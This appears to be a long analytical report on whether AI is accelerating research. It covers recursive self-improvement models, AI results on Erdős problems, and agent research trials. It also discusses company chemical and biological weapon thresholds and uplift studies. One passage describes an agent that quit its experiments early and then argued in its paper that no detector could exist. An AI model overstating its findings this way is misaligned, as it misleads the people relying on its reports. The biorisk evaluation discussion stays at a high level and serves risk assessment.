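The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects very fast AI progress but no explosion soon. He accepts that AI will outdo people in subjects where a computer can check the answers, such as formal mathematics. His main evidence against an explosion is AI's limited reliability. According to OpenAI's own records, its models could finish research tasks without help 80% of the time only if the tasks were no longer than about 15 minutes.

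Errors accumulate when an agent has to do many such tasks in a row. OpenAI's models completed 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes without human intervention. If a project needed 20 of these tasks, each with an independent 86% chance of success, the agent would finish without help only about 5% of the time. At 99% per task, it would finish about 82% of the time. Real agents can notice some of their mistakes and try again, so this calculation underestimates their success rate, but a modest gain in reliability could still greatly expand automation without any gain in originality.

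Naam contrasts OpenAI's 15-minute figure with one 44 times as long in *AI 2027*, which forecast that AI would succeed 80% of the time at 11-hour tasks by July 2026. He concedes that the two aren't directly comparable, because *AI 2027* forecast performance on a different set of tasks. The gap would be more worrying for AI Futures if the 15-minute figure came from the same kind of benchmark.

He also estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks even fully autonomous self-improvement would face diminishing returns, and he doubts that it could become a runaway process without "a major conceptual breakthrough". New concepts matter to this last step of his forecast. The earlier steps depend on reliability and diminishing returns, and a model that had never produced a new concept could still overcome the reliability problem.

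### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or in computing power for training. This happens in their model if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

return to research × research effort gained from better AI × AI capability gained from better algorithms > 1

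The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are assumed to triple every year, so the return is 1. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and is estimated to rise by about 6.5 points whenever algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The remaining quantity, the increase in research effort from one extra point on the index, has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

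Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence about that increase, so they made a rough calculation. Anthropic's researchers had reported that Claude boosted their productivity fourfold. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between early 2025, when the boost was probably near zero, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold increase over 16 points is growth of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, and it is still below 15%.

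If the loop is at 9% and the threshold is 15%, it would need to become only about 1.7 times as strong. That is much less than Naam's factor of five to ten, though the two calculations may not measure strength in the same way. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still only triples, the return to research is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself at 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and effort may well be growing faster now that companies devote much more computing power to AI agents.

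METR's November report is newer than this calculation, and a doubling of pace makes a strong loop more plausible. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR measured progress on tasks that are easy to check and warned that its index might exaggerate the real improvement. Two of the economists had already written in a note for METR (2026) that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

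Most of the obstacles in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* concern cost or experiments. Suppose training a model needs two processes that each take 50 hours, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 50.5, and any further speedup can save at most another half hour. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. It ends because the other process is no faster, whether that process needs a new concept or is just too expensive to test.

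Cunningham and colleagues think that agents might improve scores on benchmarks without producing major breakthroughs or developing "vision" and "taste". AI could then get rapidly better at optimizing algorithms while its wider economic effects lagged behind. They also think an agent might overcome this limit if, while trying to improve a benchmark score, it discovered algorithms that let models learn from very few examples and update their weights during use, which would remove the weakness that Gwern thought was holding discovery back.

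### LeCun and the expert panels

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, comes closest to a forecast that depends on a new concept. He has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a different design that would learn how the world works and use that knowledge to plan.

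If LeCun is right, adding more automated researchers of the present kind won't be enough, because they will keep improving the wrong design. But a person could supply the missing concept, and language models might bring it sooner by speeding up the people looking for it, which is all the multiplier model requires. LeCun's view is therefore a good reason to doubt that language models can replace researchers, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress in AI as a whole.

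Panels of forecasters are harder to classify. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR study about effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029. The median among superforecasters, who have outstanding records of prediction, was 8%. The study predates the discoveries of 2026, so its participants might answer differently now.

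The Forecasting Research Institute also asks experts and superforecasters about the future of AI, but the median answer of such a panel doesn't show why its members gave their forecasts. One member may expect slow progress because models seem unable to form new concepts, and another because power stations take years to build. If an AI system produced a verified new concept, the first member should change their forecast a great deal and the second hardly at all.

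## Measured effects of AI on research

If AI is already speeding up research, people should be making discoveries faster. In 2026 this was happening in some fields but, as far as anyone could tell, not in others. The companies that build AI models hold the best evidence about AI research itself, and they choose what to publish.

### Looking for a change of slope

In August 2026, METR plotted public records of discoveries over time and looked for lines that had become steeper since about January, when it thought AI's effects might have started to show. It counted any advance in public knowledge, whether or not anyone credited AI. This avoids disputes about credit and includes discoveries by people who used AI as well as by AI alone. However, a steeper line doesn't show what caused the change. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

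METR thinks mathematics has probably accelerated, though the famous lists of open problems are too short to show much. One of the more useful lists is Ben Green's, which has about 100 problems. Mathematicians solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In the eight months or so after Green revised the list in December 2025, three more were at least partly solved, two of them with AI. At the earlier rate, the chance of three or more solutions in eight months would be about 13%. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is on another list, is slight further evidence of acceleration.

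There are many more Erdős problems, and the number solved per year rose in 2026 as AI systems began contributing. But it had also risen in 2024, and METR can't explain that rise. METR also had to guess when people solved each problem, using the year of the paper cited on Bloom's website, although Bloom warns against using his site this way.

The clearest change is in the number of papers. Mathematicians posted an average of 368 combinatorics preprints a month in 2025, then 377 in January 2026 and 743 in July. METR doesn't treat these figures as a count of discoveries. AI can double the number of papers just by making them quicker to write.

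For algorithms, METR followed seven long-running records:

| Record | What people try to improve | Recent history |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT | Time to train a small language model | Regular progress since September 2025, with five contributions credited to AI |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train a program that classifies images | An AI system cut the record by about 23% |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed piece of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
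| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial optimization program | Annual gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a public set of optimization problems | Busiest in late 2019 and early 2020 |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program | About 50 rating points a year |
| Matrix multiplication | Lowest proved power of n in the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices | 2.3713 since 2024 |

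None of the seven records shows a clear acceleration. METR found this puzzling, because TTT-Discover had beaten earlier results on almost everything its developers tried, at very little cost. But the lack of acceleration is weaker evidence than it sounds, because several of the records could hardly have shown a change by August. Gurobi hadn't yet had its annual release, for instance, and nobody had broken the compression record for nearly three years.

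METR suggests four reasons why some fields might have sped up more than others. People may be spending far more on AI in some fields, most obviously in the search for software vulnerabilities, where reports have risen sharply. Models may be better at some kinds of problems. Companies may be keeping improvements to their own algorithms secret. Some fields also have better records, which makes an acceleration easier to see.

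Forecasts depend on which reason matters most. If it is a lack of spending, progress on algorithms could speed up as soon as somebody pays for the search. If these problems are just hard for AI, extra money would achieve little. If it is secrecy, the acceleration may already have happened.

### After METR's note

The note came out before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim in September, and a much larger release followed on 6 October. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company said an unreleased model had solved at least 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. Only 127 of the solutions came with code that a computer can check, and OpenAI did not say which problems the model had failed to solve.

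One result may have changed a trend that METR had found to be flat. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) lists a matrix-multiplication result "at 2.25". If this is the power in the table, the power fell by about 0.12, roughly 50 times its total fall between 2010 and 2024. The result isn't practical yet, because nobody has found a case where the new method runs faster on a real computer. OpenAI also withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, all three from the group without machine-checked proofs, so it is worth waiting for mathematicians to check the rest.

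METR had not listed an updated count among its *Notes* by mid-November. An updated count would probably show a much stronger acceleration in mathematics, but it would still be hard to say how much the field had gained. Hindustan Times reports that 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter about the AI companies' approach after the Navier–Stokes claim. They worried that using open problems to test models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding.

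### Small gains in a speed contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is the most thoroughly documented of METR's algorithm series. METR (2026) used Anthropic's coding agent to help grade the speedrun's first 77 records by how obvious each idea was and where it came from. Together, these records made training 31 times faster. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as moving to a newer software library or adapting a known technique, accounted for a factor of about 21, and deeper ideas for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

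The origins of the ideas are just as relevant to arguments about novelty. Imported techniques made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3.0 times, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6 times, for a combined speedup of roughly 31 times. People did nearly all of this work, and they made most of their progress with recorded knowledge. Only one of the first 20 records rested on an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones, perhaps because contestants had used up the techniques that were easy to import.

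By April 2026, four records credited an AI system alongside a person. METR graded all four as shallow or moderate, and none used an invented idea. They look minor beside a human invention such as Muon, partly because there are only four of them. If a third of recent records are inventions, four picked at random would include none about 20% of the time. METR therefore says the four look much like a sample of recent human contributions. One of the AI systems also found that the training program had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months.

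The public record leaves out failures by both people and AI. According to The Decoder, the two contributors METR interviewed said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reported the failures as well as the successes of an experiment he called autoresearch. He let an agent work for two days on the training of a small language model. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. About 97% of the attempts therefore failed, and the helpful changes contributed about half a percent each on average.

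In the successful changes that Cunningham and Shetty describe, the agent mostly adjusted numerical settings. It even changed the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. A gain from a new seed is usually luck rather than a better method, but the gains on the larger model suggest that many of the other changes were real improvements. Karpathy hadn't found these improvements himself, but he said that the work was "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)".

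Larger searches have produced better results. The AI company Prime Intellect ran two agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. After about 10,000 runs, the better agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, no model matched the human record of 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 came closest, with 2,726. If the rules were the same, people had regained a clear lead, possibly with AI's help.

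### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that companies announce AI's mathematical successes but not its failures, so nobody knows the success rate. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test that measures a success rate. From the Erdős problems still open in August 2026, Bloom picked 68 conjectures that seemed the most difficult and interesting. A model gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It can search a stored collection of mathematics papers but has no internet access. It must write a proof or disproof that passes an automatic check in Lean.

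A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the costs of the two solutions as $218 and $247. If failed attempts are included, the average cost per solution is about $10,000, which is still modest for a result that would merit a paper in a leading journal.

Epoch AI, the research organization behind the test, then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, Astra solved these five:

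| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems, and all of them failed. If every problem had the same 3% chance of being solved on each attempt, the probability of six successes in six attempts at problem 74 would be less than one in a billion. Evidently, Astra could solve only a minority of the problems.

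Spending more led to only two more solved problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main test. The two don't include problem 1, which Astra had already solved during the main test, but at a cost of $405, which was over the limit. The additional attempts weren't systematic, and spending the money differently might have worked better.

One of these solutions is to Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 and called perhaps his first serious problem. It asks how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if no two groups of them have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that, however large n is, the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best earlier construction had reached about 22% of 2^n. Astra disproved the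 conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if n is large enough.

Its disproof uses linear algebra to construct suitable sets of numbers, so it doesn't obviously contain a new concept. Adamczewski and Bloom say more generally that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas in a new way, and that experts may need time to tell whether any of the ideas is new. Astra is unlikely to have succeeded through recall, because nobody had published a solution to any of the 68 problems. At first look, its six disproofs for problem 74 also seem to use three distinct arguments.

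The test may underestimate what models can do, because they have to translate everything into Lean. An OpenAI model's disproof of a famous Erdős conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on.

Less selective collections of problems can make AI look more capable than it is. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, solved nine of 353 Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each, according to the Russian news report *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine solutions covered only seven separate problems, and that only four of those were unambiguously solved. According to the news report, the system still could not solve problems that required extensive new theory.

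A forecaster who treated Astra's 3% score as a lasting measure of what AI could solve would have been wrong within about five weeks. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's model didn't work under the test's limits, so its results aren't directly comparable with Astra's.

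Some optimists were wrong too. METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August that AI would solve about 99% of current questions in mathematics by the end of 2026. Two months before that deadline, 51 of Bloom's 68 questions were still open.

### Two rejected papers

Much AI research has no precise question and no way to check the answer, unlike an Erdős problem that someone has stated in Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main question from an unpublished paper, whose answer the agents couldn't look up. They asked the paper's original authors to review what the agents wrote.

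The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for graphics chips.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

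The agents went wrong mainly in how they responded to disappointing early experiments, not in originality. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued in its paper that no such detector could exist. Both agents had begun with hypotheses much like the authors' own, and the personas paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, but only 2 for quality and 1 for clarity.

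An AI reviewer rejected every draft the agents wrote and raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They could generate reasonable ideas but were bad at deciding which ones deserved more work. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor reasoning or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

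A second attempt at the table question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, had a similar result. This agent found real data that had changed over time, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, before it could properly test its best idea.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers had also publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement was near, which they disclose. Bias seems unlikely to fully explain the reviewers' judgments, since both papers broke the conference's page limit. A more serious concern is that AI progress may not depend much on open-ended research, because companies may be able to make substantial progress by improving things they can score automatically.

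### What the companies report

Anthropic argues that people can't tell from public benchmarks how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that they need evidence from inside AI companies. The companies publish some, but most of it comes from metrics they define and measure themselves.

| Self-reported claim | How the company defines it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research | Research work that Claude leads under human supervision, as of August 2026; the share was under 1% in February | Whether the ratings are right, since Anthropic's own models made them |
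| Anthropic: no sustained twofold acceleration | Research has not stayed at twice its earlier pace | Shorter bursts and smaller gains |
| OpenAI: it has an "automated research intern" | A system that can do well-defined tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time, under human direction | Whether it can choose worthwhile problems |

Anthropic's two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Claude doing a large share of the work doesn't by itself imply a large acceleration. If Claude did 26% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

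Code is a similar case. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it. METR's August note quotes a clearer example from Google, where AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in training the Gemini models 23% faster but shortened the training as a whole by only 1%.

METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled seems to conflict with the company's finding of no sustained doubling. The two may cover different periods or measure different things.

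OpenAI's claim is the hardest to express as a speed. An intern who handles a few days' work at a time could save a team a lot of time or very little, depending on how much supervision the work needs. The company also advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the smaller model's 81-page safety document doesn't mention this help.

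### Which model of research fits

When agents work alone, the results look most like the apple-picking model, in which AI quickly finds what it can and further progress requires a stronger AI. Astra solved two Erdős problems on every attempt but never solved most of the others. Spending ten times as much added little, but a newer OpenAI model solved many more. Karpathy's agent likewise found a batch of small improvements that he had missed.

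The multiplier model fits other evidence better. The number of combinatorics papers doubled in six months, presumably because mathematicians were using AI to write them, and METR thought Anthropic's staff gained mainly from AI assistance. The idea that AI fully replaces researchers fits worst. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study never managed to do the whole job, and under OpenAI's own definition of its intern, people still set the direction.

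Most of this evidence comes from problems with a score or a checker, where AI should do best, so it is weaker evidence about the rest of science. The most important improvements may also be missing from the public record. METR considers it quite plausible that AI companies are finding more efficient algorithms at an increasing rate and not disclosing them. Seven flat public records are consistent with either undisclosed acceleration or no acceleration.

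Outsiders can't fully test the companies' best systems. Anthropic limited how much Fable 5 helps with frontier AI development and, according to METR, at first didn't tell users when the limits applied. Kirgis and colleagues therefore couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model in their study. The company's staff may be getting considerably more help than any outside experiment can measure.

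## Known and novel weapons in risk assessments

Most of the evidence on AI research concerns experts, who could have done much of the same work more slowly without AI. People who assess the risk of biological and chemical weapons must also consider novices. They distinguish two dangers: AI might help many more people make existing weapons, or it might help a few skilled people make one with no precedent. OpenAI and Anthropic both make this distinction in their safety policies, so a judgement about what a model can invent affects which safeguards they apply.

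### The thresholds now in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, has two similar thresholds, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2 when it assesses its models. (CB stands for chemical and biological.)

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could then do | What the company plans to do |
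|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Put safeguards in place before release |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, non-novel weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve its existing protections |
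| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody at all if the model can do the whole job through connected equipment | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or produce a regulated or novel one without human involvement | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Develop and use a novel weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses of the model |

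The two lower thresholds require no discovery, because the weapons already exist. The upper ones mostly concern novel threats. OpenAI describes Critical capabilities as posing a "qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". But a model can also reach the Critical threshold if it is connected to laboratory equipment and completes the whole process without a person. This applies to regulated threats as well as novel ones, so a model that never produced an original idea could in principle reach the threshold.

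OpenAI and Anthropic both measure how much a model helps against a baseline from a fixed year. OpenAI's baseline is what a novice could do with the tools of 2021, and the baseline for Anthropic's CB-2 is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A company therefore can't argue that its model falls below the threshold just because a competitor's model would have helped as much.

If a model crosses the upper threshold, OpenAI's policy calls for a halt, while Anthropic's calls for wider use of its ASL-3 protections. These include automatic filters on conversations, vetting of users who need an exemption, and security against theft of the model's weights. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic has committed to these protections whatever its competitors do. Anthropic recommends stronger security for the whole industry but doesn't promise to adopt it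 alone.

OpenAI's wording may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was on the way. The April 2025 version still applied when OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October, according to *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026).

### The May 2026 revision of CB-2

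Anthropic has changed its upper threshold twice. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, which meant the threshold depended on who received the help. In February 2026, as Williams and Freund describe, the company divided chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel ones.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, gives the first wording of the novel threshold. A model met this threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Since 26 May, a model has had to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent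 PhD graduates from leading universities. The model meets the threshold if it lets this team do work, from design to use, that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists.

If a model made such a team twice as fast but the team still needed its specialist, the model might have met the February threshold but wouldn't meet the current one.

*Claude Opus 4.8*, a critical review on LessWrong, argues that the new threshold weakens the policy because it is "strictly harder" to pass. It also objects that the new wording treats the shortage of top specialists as the only obstacle that counts. The second objection is good, since a model might create just as much danger by removing several smaller obstacles.

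But the current threshold is easier to meet in one respect, because it includes weapons about as bad as COVID-19, while the February version applied only to far worse ones. A model that could replace a specialist in developing one of these less severe weapons would meet only the current threshold. In practice, the critic is probably right about the models of 2026, which already help experts in many ways but lack a leading specialist's judgement.

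The difference mattered in June, when Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Under the February wording, the remaining question would largely have been how much damage the resulting weapons could do.

Anthropic has explained the change only briefly. In the policy's public history, Anthropic (2026) calls it a revision "to better track the threat model of concern." According to the LessWrong critic, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days after the change took effect, calls it a clarification. "Revision" is more accurate, because the change affects which models qualify.

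*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related doubt about the evidence on Opus 4.8, because Anthropic skipped some new evaluations after judging the model no more capable overall than Mythos. But Opus 4.8 had done better than Mythos on two of the chemical and biological tests. The threshold had also just changed, so results gathered to assess the old threshold didn't necessarily show whether a model met the new one.

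### Spreading expertise and extending it

People who say AI only recombines what others have written often mean it as reassurance. Whether it should be reassuring depends on which of two arguments about risk they are answering.

The first is about the spread of expertise:

1. Some dangerous weapons already exist, and part of what their makers knew is on record.
2. Most people can't use that record, because they would have to find the relevant parts, understand them and notice which ones are wrong.
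3. A system that retrieves and explains the record well does some of this for them.
4. More people therefore become capable of an attack, and a few of them may attempt one.

A model could increase the risk from a known weapon without contributing a new idea or making the weapon more dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20,000 people have the necessary skills and that one in a million of such people attempts an attack each year. The world can then expect one attempt every 50 years. If a model brought two million more people up to the same level, and they were as likely to try, there would be about two attempts a year.

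The example also shows why it matters how many novices a model helps. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's High threshold for not specifying whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If there are two million novices, 0.01% is only 200 people.

The weak point of this argument is uplift, the help a system gives a novice beyond what a search engine and a textbook would give. A system that only retrieves is harmless in this respect if it provides no such help, but whether it does has little to do with originality.

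The second argument is that a system that can reason might extend expertise by helping a skilled team design something nobody has recorded, which usually means at least a new combination. Fewer people could use this help, and Anthropic thinks a catastrophe would require several individually unlikely events, in which a well-resourced team attempts the work in violation of international agreements, succeeds, and then releases the result on purpose or by accident. If each event had a 10% chance, again an invented figure, the chance of all of them happening would be one in 1,000. Anthropic still treats the threat as a priority because the damage could be so severe.

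If models couldn't go beyond recorded knowledge, the second argument would be much weaker. That would be reassuring, because defenders can prepare for known threats, whereas OpenAI notes that society would have few safeguards against a severe novel one. But the first argument would be just as strong, so a model that only recombines what is known would not necessarily be safe.

Recombination can also contribute to the second danger. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists two reasons for thinking the model had probably crossed CB-1. The model gave specific information that could save even experts substantial time, and it was good at recombination, in the sense of combining knowledge from different fields. An expert would presumably benefit more from recombination than a novice would.

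### The tacit-knowledge objection

Sceptics of the first argument reply that reading about laboratory work is very different from doing it. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which models may lack because they learn mainly from what people have written. Even a model that had this knowledge might be unable to pass it on. On this view, a novice with perfect instructions could still fail, just as reading a good book on the violin doesn't make someone a violinist.

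According to Anthropic's February report, experts disagree about how important tacit knowledge is. The company gives this as one reason it can't easily turn test scores into an estimate of real-world risk.

Tests of written plans do not answer the objection. In one trial for Anthropic, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used Claude without safeguards and the other had only the internet. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average and the internet group 25%, an uplift of about 2.5 times. This was slightly below the 2.8 threshold Anthropic had set for stronger protections. Every participant made critical errors. The trial shows that the model greatly improved people's plans, but it did not test whether they could carry them out.

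Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either language models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. If the groups were about equal in size, four people completed it in the AI group and five in the internet group.

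There were too few successes for the comparison to show that AI made no difference. Four people finished in the AI group and five in the internet group, so by a standard approximation, the true completion rate with AI could be anywhere from about a fifth of the internet group's rate to nearly three times that rate. But about 95% of the people given mid-2025 models failed to finish, which is evidence against the idea that those models could turn novices in general into competent laboratory workers.

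Individual tasks produced more successes and therefore more information. Pooling them, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have more than doubled the chance of success or reduced it by about a quarter. If this is a 95% interval and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85% chance that AI helped.

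A modest gain on each task can matter in a long project. If a project needs three tasks in a row and AI multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4, it multiplies the chance of finishing by 2.7. The same calculation for the two ends of the interval gives 0.4 and 18, though the completion rates make anything near 18 very unlikely for the models in the trial.

The result is weaker evidence about 2026 models, and how much weaker depends on why the novices failed. If they mainly lacked practice, the result may still largely apply, because a better model can't practise for them. If the older models gave them vague or mistaken advice, or they didn't know what to ask, newer models could help much more. The completion rates don't show which explanation is right, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published.

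Some evidence suggests that models have picked up practical knowledge. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, while human experts scored 22.1%. More of what experts know may be on record than the objection implies, although choosing the right answer about an experiment is easier than doing it.

The objection is also weak against the second argument. A team of trained scientists already has the practical skills but may lack a rare specialist's judgement about what to try. If a model could run laboratory equipment by itself, as in OpenAI's second route to Critical, human manual skill would no longer be a barrier.

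### What the companies found in 2026

Anthropic's assessments have changed steadily on CB-1 but hardly at all on CB-2. In February, Anthropic thought Claude Opus 4.6 potentially met the CB-1 threshold but not the CB-2 threshold. By the time it assessed Mythos Preview, it thought a model had probably crossed CB-1. In July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and it later reached the same view of Mythos 5.1.

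The words "treated as" matter because Anthropic's position on CB-1 is a precaution. Anthropic has not shown that novices can make weapons with Claude's help, and it stressed its uncertainty in its February report. It began using ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. The laboratory trial is therefore compatible with Anthropic's position.

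Surprisingly, the February report rated the risk from novel weapons ("low", with substantial uncertainty) higher than the risk from known ones ("very low but not negligible"). One likely reason is that Anthropic's filters were aimed at known weapons and didn't cover everything that might help with a novel one, partly because such broad restrictions could obstruct useful research in the life sciences. By June, Anthropic had introduced protections for both, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, even though it judged that Mythos 5 met only CB-1.

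OpenAI has drawn a similar line. On 30 October it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to organizations it approves. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model High, not Critical, in biology and chemistry. By contrast, OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, as its *Path to Astra* announced.

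GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as Astra but refuses fewer questions. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and answered 63.3% correctly, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and answered 78.3% correctly. OpenAI says there was no extra training in biology, so that can't explain the gap. A model can therefore score low on such a test because it refuses questions, even when it has the knowledge to answer them.

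OpenAI corrects for this by also calculating a score that counts every refusal as correct. This raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score to 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI takes as a sign of High capability. With this adjustment, the model passed the threshold for High capability on three of four evaluations.

### Testing for an invention nobody has made

Correcting for refusals is possible because each question has a known answer. Examiners who test for known facts can write an answer key, give the same questions to human experts and compare the scores, but no answer key exists for a weapon that nobody has invented. A discovery system for computer chips has a verifier that runs the program, whereas the only conclusive check on a new weapon would be to make it and see whether it worked. No responsible examiner would do this, because the test itself would be catastrophic.

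Anthropic has relied on substitutes. The February report lists these among the evidence on novel biological weapons, with results for Opus 4.6 unless the table says otherwise:

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about creative engineering with harmless biological agents | 60.3% | 14% for people with PhDs |
| Difficult problems that combine data analysis with biological reasoning | 61.5% | 57.3% for people |
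| Basic processing of genetic data (Claude Opus 4.5) | 73.2% | 62.3% for human experts |
| PhD-level experts writing a difficult laboratory protocol with the model | 5.6 critical failures on average | Anthropic could rule out the capability at 1.8 or more |
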